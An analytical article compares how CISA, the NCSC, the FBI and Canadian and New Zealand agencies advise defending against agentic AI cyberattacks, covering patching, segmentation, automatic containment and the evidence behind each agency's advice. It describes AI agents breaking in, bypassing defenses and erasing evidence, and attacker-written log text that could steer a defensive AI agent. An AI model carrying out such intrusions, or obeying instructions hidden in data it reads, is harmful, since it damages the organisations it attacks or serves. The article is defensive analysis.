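Reducing exposure moved from third on CISA's 2022 list to first on its newer one, and CISA now asks for more than closed ports. Patching stayed second. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) moved from first to third, though CISA raised the standard for it. The newer list adds minimum permissions and segmentation, which both limit what an intruder can do after entry. CISA didn't say that either list was ranked, so the order only hints at its priorities.

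The advice on response changed more. In 2022 CISA told organizations to appoint a crisis team and hold a tabletop exercise. In 2026 it wants them to make and test their containment decisions before an incident.

Some of these changes began before AI agents were a problem. In 2017, Australia's signals intelligence agency was asking organizations to patch the most dangerous flaws within 48 hours. The US National Security Agency recommended that networks "assume breach" in 2021, and in 2023 CISA ordered federal agencies to take management interfaces off the open internet or put strict access controls in front of them. The NCSC's priorities also hardly changed during 2026. In May, months before it saw the rise in agentic attacks, it was already telling organizations to update internet-facing systems first and warning them that they might have to retire some old technology, according to The Record.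 Automatic containment is most plausibly a response to autonomous attackers, because the FBI justifies it by their speed.

The agencies' forecasts have a mixed record. In 2025 the NCSC thought a fully automated advanced attack unlikely before 2027, according to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*. That May it gave the public general advice, mainly to maintain strong security practices and up-to-date defenses. The forecast may still prove technically right, since people still choose the targets and oversee the operation, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. But in September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which AI did most of the work, and even partly automated attacks give defenders less time to react.

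### Who may cut a system off

The FBI wants systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and staff to review these actions afterwards. The NCSC's Dave Chismon, by contrast, thinks a person must weigh each defensive action. CISA takes a middle position, having people carry out the steps but deciding beforehand which steps they may take.

Following the FBI's advice on credentials makes its advice on containment safer to carry out. Revoking a permanent key by mistake stops every program that shares it, while revoking a short-lived token issued to one program for a single task interrupts only that task until the system issues another. Automating revocation before replacing shared permanent keys is therefore much riskier.

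The FBI also recommends that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information be unable to change system settings without human approval, because attackers can hide instructions in that information. This is harder to reconcile with automatic containment, because security logs contain text that attackers wrote, such as the names their programs give when they connect. Taken literally, the rule would forbid an AI agent to read logs and then isolate machines on its own. Firms can probably satisfy both recommendations by letting an AI raise the alarm while fixed rules decide which machines the system may cut off.

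### Doing the basics faster or assuming entry

In its November post on familiar weaknesses, the NCSC argued that established practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That month the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with old weaknesses that AI could find. On this view, defenders should adopt the practices they already know they need, but sooner.

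Other agencies assume that an intruder will get in. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) tells network defenders that organizations "should assume that they will be compromised", because zero-days are hard to prevent and AI leaves less time to patch everything else. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells operators of critical infrastructure that "prevention alone is not enough." Its November advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), warns that an agent can find weak points, bypass defenses and erase the evidence in one continuous operation, and that scanning and exploitation can take minutes instead of days or weeks. Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) reports an expert's warning that patching alone cannot solve the problem.

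The two sides recommend much the same measures. New Zealand's agency also asks for minimum standards and timely patching, and Canada's says the fundamentals still work. The June statement, which both agencies signed, tells leaders to get the basics right and to assume that breaches will occur. Even the NCSC says an internet-facing system may already be compromised if its owner can't scan, patch or monitor it.

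The agencies differ over what defenders should do next, partly because they write for different readers. A power company with a security team can work on containing intrusions, while a small firm with nobody monitoring its systems is better off with automatic updates and passkeys.

Segmentation also comes late in most of the lists, perhaps partly because it is slow to put in place. The Cloud Security Alliance makes the fullest case for it, yet its plan starts with replacing and patching internet-facing equipment and leaves segmentation to the second phase. It says that in complex networks, changing a firewall rule can take weeks or months, and fine-grained segmentation can take years and break working systems if engineers rush it. It makes an exception for industrial equipment that can't be patched or disconnected, where it recommends at least two firewalls in a row from different makers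 so that an intruder needs more than one zero-day.

A case from Italy supports assuming that attackers will get in. According to Otto, Italy's cybersecurity agency observed a campaign in which one AI agent coordinated five others. The agents broke into one machine and used it to reach systems that had no direct connection to the internet. Since those systems were already isolated in that way, only a boundary inside the network, better-protected accounts or a quick response could still have protected them.

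### The evidence each agency cites

The June statement rests on a forecast that AI models will exceed industry expectations within months, and it cites no incidents. New Zealand's agency relies on industry reports that AI can find flaws. Canada's October bulletin draws mainly on Microsoft's account of Storm-0940, but by late November the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had itself observed that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organizations for several months. The agency noted that being targeted doesn't mean being compromised.

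CISA has the most direct experience, having responded to "numerous" incidents. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA also hasn't published which controls failed in those incidents, so outsiders can't check whether its recommendations address those failures.

The NCSC discussed cases in November and a laboratory result, Zero Energy, in December. It warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Still, it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet government baselines such as Cyber Essentials. The NCSC's first priority is the internet-facing edge, although the test mostly measured what happens after entry. That priority makes sense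 if defenders can no longer rely on a network's internal defenses to stop an attacker. The result is at least as good a reason to invest in detection, since the NCSC also expects such attacks to be detectable.

The agencies' advice is no more independent than their incident alerts. The Canadian agency contributed to CISA's alert, which refers readers to publications from the FBI, Canada and the NCSC.

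Agencies may also favor the basics because of the cases they see. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organizations neglect the basics. In a year, attacks that the basics would have stopped succeed against 10 percent of those 900, and attacks that the basics can't stop succeed against 1 percent of all 1,000. An agency that investigates all 100 incidents finds that the basics would have prevented 90. It would be right to recommend the basics to the public. But the other 100 organizations already do them, so every breach they suffer is one the basics can't stop, and they should spend their next dollar on limiting the damage.

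Agencies also hear about only some attacks. The FBI's Countershift campaign aims partly to get intrusions reported sooner, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects future attacks to be more targeted and harder to detect. If it is right, the attacks reported to agencies could continue to look preventable even as a growing share of unreported attacks are not preventable.
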